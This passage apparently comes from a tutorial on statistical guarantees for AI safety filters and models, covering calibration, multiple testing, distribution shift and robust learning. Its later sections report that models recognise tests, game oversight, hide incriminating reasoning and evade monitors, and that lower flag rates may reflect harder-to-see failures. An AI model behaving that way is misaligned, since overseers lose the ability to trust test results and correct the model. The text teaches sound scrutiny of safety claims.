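Some failure rates don't fall steadily as one turns the setting. The share of false alarms among flagged requests, for example, can go up and down as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, cover such cases by treating each candidate setting λ as a hypothesis to test:

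1. List N settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit α. With a loss of 0 or 1, this can be the probability of seeing so few failures if the risk were exactly α.
3. Keep settings according to a multiple-testing rule, one that limits to δ the chance of keeping any setting whose risk exceeds α.

The theorem is that

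Pr[ R(λ) ≤ α for every setting λ that the method keeps ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Because the statement covers all the kept settings at once, the developer may reuse the same data to choose the most convenient one. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

Both theorems hold for any network and any D, but the calibration requests must be independent draws from D. Neither theorem guarantees a useful system, because a set that lists every policy always contains the correct one.

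*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of dangerous systems should routinely supply quantitative guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. It points out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. The proposed approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. The verifier could produce a proof covering all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

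In the simplest empirical version, a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, so its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on the same kind of road. Confidence in that conclusion is fairly low, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. For 99% confidence, the car would have to drive about 4.6 million miles without a failure.

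### What the claim leaves open

A reviewer can start by checking which event's probability the claim bounds. Suppose the claim allows errors on at most 5% of all requests, and 2% of requests are unsafe. A filter that flags nothing is wrong on 2% of requests, so it meets the target even though it stops no unsafe requests. If the harm comes from unsafe requests getting through, the reviewer needs the failure rate among unsafe requests.

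The main conversation tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, count a response as safe if OpenAI's policies don't disallow it. The measured error rates depend on that definition and leave out any harm the policies overlook. The test cases come from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so they can't serve as ε for ordinary use. In another test, the model resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it through instructions hidden in outside content. This is a rate per attempt, so if an attacker made 1,000 attempts, each with an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 88%.

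The scale of use matters too. A failure rate of ε = 0.001 over a billion requests permits a million failures. If society would accept only 100, ε has to be one in ten million, and showing this at 99% confidence takes about 46 million test requests without a failure. (A limit on the number of failures is also no limit on the damage, if rare failures are far more costly than the rest.)

Failures can also be concentrated in one group of requests. With ε = 0.05, the system may fail on every request from a group that makes up 5% of traffic. If a group makes up a share w of traffic, the claim limits its failure rate only to ε/w. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% within the 5% group, the developer could test 90 of its requests and would need to find no failures. Collecting those 90 takes about 1,800 requests from general traffic. A reviewer should therefore ask which groups the developer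 tested separately.

### Many claims, and choices made after the test

A safety report may contain 100 such claims, each with δ = 0.01. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, which gives no assurance that all 100 hold together. With δ = 0.0001 for each claim, they all hold together with probability at least 0.99. For a fixed filter at ε = 0.05, this raises the number of test requests it must handle without a failure from 90 to only 180. The reviewer has to count every test the developer ran, including those missing from the report.

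The next question is whether the developer changed the class or the threshold after seeing the test data. The best of many candidates can do well by luck, as in the classroom exercise with random labels. If 100 filters each have a risk just above 5% and err independently, the probability that at least one gets all 90 test requests right is about 63%, far above the claimed δ of 0.01.

*Learn then Test* offers two corrections. The Bonferroni rule keeps a threshold only if its p-value is at most δ/N. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 requests, a threshold then passes with at most 25 errors, instead of the 34 allowed for a single threshold fixed in advance. Alternatively, the developer can order the thresholds in advance, test each at the full δ and stop at the first that fails. Each threshold may then make up to 34 errors. This method doesn't need to divide δ by N, because a bad threshold can pass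 only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Selection can also distort comparisons between systems. OpenAI's card compares GPT-6 Astra with older models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and notes that the attacks used were designed to defeat the older models. That choice partly explains the older models' lower scores. To check whether Astra's robustness extends beyond its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

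### When use differs from the test

All these checks concern the distribution D that the developer tested. Let D′ be the distribution the system meets in use. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event:

TV(D, D′) = sup |D(A) − D′(A)|, over all events A.

"The system fails" is one such event, so its probability can't rise by more than this distance. Writing R_D for the risk under D,

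R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + TV(D, D′).

With a risk of 5% and a distance of 0.10, the failure rate in use is at most 15%. The failure rate can equal this bound. In the earlier example, the cutoff filter's error rate rose from 3% to 40% when users reworded blocked requests. If nothing else changed, the distance is 0.37, and the bound is also 40%.

A developer can use the bound if some outside fact limits the distance, such as that a new app contributes at most 10% of requests while the rest stay as they were. Samples alone often can't establish such a limit. Suppose test traffic is spread evenly over a billion possible requests, and traffic in use is spread evenly over a random half of them. The distance is 0.5, but samples of 1,000 from each will almost certainly contain no repeats and have no requests in common, so the developer can't use them to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

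Measuring the one event that matters is much easier. If the developer draws 90 new requests from D′ and the filter gets them all right, the original claim holds for D′, however far D′ is from the original distribution. But the developer can run this test only after the change has happened.

### Guarding against nearby distributions in advance

Distributionally robust learning asks for a low failure rate under every distribution within some distance of D. In August 2026, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, worked out what this costs in examples. They describe a shift by the factor L(x, y) by which it multiplies the probability of each case. For a chosen order k above 1 and radius ρ, they allow every shift with

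(E[L^k] − 1)/(k(k − 1)) ≤ ρ,

where the expectation is under D. For k = 2, the left-hand side is half the variance of L.

The worst shift is easy to find for a loss of 0 or 1. An adversary who wants as many failures as possible multiplies the probability of every failure by one factor and of every success by another, since uneven factors would use up more of the allowance for the same effect. To raise the failure rate from p to q, these factors must be q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p). Their variance is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting it equal to 2ρ gives the worst-case failure rate

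q = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

as long as p is below 1/(1 + 2ρ). Above that, the adversary can make the system fail every time.

If ρ = 0.1, the factor L can have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the error rate of a filter can rise from 5% to 14.7%. Rarer failures can grow by a larger factor. For example, an error rate of 0.01% can rise 46-fold, to 0.46%. To keep the worst case at 5%, the ordinary error rate has to be about 0.86%. For the SVM on 20 features with a perfect filter available, this raises the required sample size from 1,391 requests to about 7,855.

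The theorem gives the general cost. In the realizable setting, the best possible sample size is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) · max{ 1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^(k/(k−1)) },

with constants that depend on k. For k = 2, the second expression in the brackets is ρ/ε². At ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 it is 40, compared with 20 for the first. At ε = 0.005 it is 4,000, compared with 200. In the agnostic setting, the exponent of 1/ε stays at 2 for k of 2 or more and rises to k/(k − 1) for smaller k. The developer doesn't need a new training method, because the worst-case rate never falls as the ordinary rate rises. ERM already minimizes both on the sample, and it attains these sample sizes up to logarithmic factors.

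The guarantee has two gaps. First, the developer has to choose ρ, and data collected before the change can't show how large the change will be. Second, the shifts in the set only multiply the probabilities in D, so if a new way of disguising unsafe requests never occurs under D, it has probability zero in every shift, whatever the radius. A filter with zero risk under D therefore has a worst-case risk of zero by this measure, even though it may fail on every disguised request.

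### A system that recognizes the test

A test can itself be such a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). One is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, called evaluation awareness, than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests.

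The inference from test to use breaks when the model's behaviour depends on recognizing the test. A model that recognizes every test but acts the same way in use has the same failure rate in both. Suppose instead that every test case contains some cue that real cases lack, and that the model always behaves safely when it sees the cue but may not otherwise. Its failure rate under D is zero, so even a million test cases would produce no failures, but its failure rate in use could be anything. The total variation distance is 1, which makes the bound based on it vacuous. The Cressie–Read bound doesn't cover cases without the cue, because they have probability zero under D.

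Imperfect recognition weakens the inference by a calculable amount. Suppose the model recognizes a share a of test cases and never fails on those, fails at rate r on the others, and never mistakes real use for a test. If recognition is unrelated to how hard a case is, the failure rate in testing is (1 − a)r. A test result of at most ε therefore shows only that

r ≤ ε/(1 − a).

The failure rate in use may be as high as 10% when ε = 0.001 and a = 0.99, and as high as 100% when ε = 0.05 and a = 0.95.

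Nobody knows the value of a for current models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra counts cases where the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A separate category, oversight gaming, covers cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Neither count includes recognition that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra already recognized tests silently. He sees the successor's similar scores as a sign of decline, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

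If the developer grades a random sample of real traffic afterwards, the model has no cue that it is being tested. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's external use that involves tools. But this counts only the failures that the monitor notices, so the event being measured is a detected failure. If the monitor catches half of all failures, the true rate is twice the observed one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. It also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitors, largely in tests that instructed it to do so.

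The same card reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With a sample this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The model may really behave better, it may have recognized the simulation, or its failures may have become harder to see. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, raised this problem in June when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. Checking this would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, it wrote, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

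### Whether such a guarantee is worth having

One view is that the guarantee is valuable because a reviewer can inspect its assumptions. Every check above starts from something the claim states, and most produce a number that the developer can improve by collecting more data or testing a particular group. Dalrymple and colleagues add that quantified claims let a society set a required level of safety, such as how often accidents of a given size may happen.

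The opposing view is that the assumptions that matter most are the ones nobody can verify. A 99% confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, so a precise figure may make people trust a system whose behaviour in use no one has measured. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this about testing. They note that any empirical evaluation depends on inputs being similar in testing and in use, so it can't easily rule out that a system detects when it is being tested. Their remedy, a proof relative to a world model, replaces that assumption with the assumption that the world model covers every effect relevant to safety, which a sample can't establish either.

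Which view is right depends on the system. The filter on 20 features is a fixed formula, so it can't treat a test differently from real traffic unless the features differ, and its developer can keep sampling real traffic. With 1,000 labelled requests a week and at most 26 errors in each weekly sample, the developer can state with 99% joint confidence that the error rate was below 5% in every week of the year. This claim is useful, although it covers only past weeks. For a model that may recognize tests and evade monitors, the same calculation correctly bounds the error rate on the test distribution, but a claim that the model is safe in use has to be supported by other evidence.
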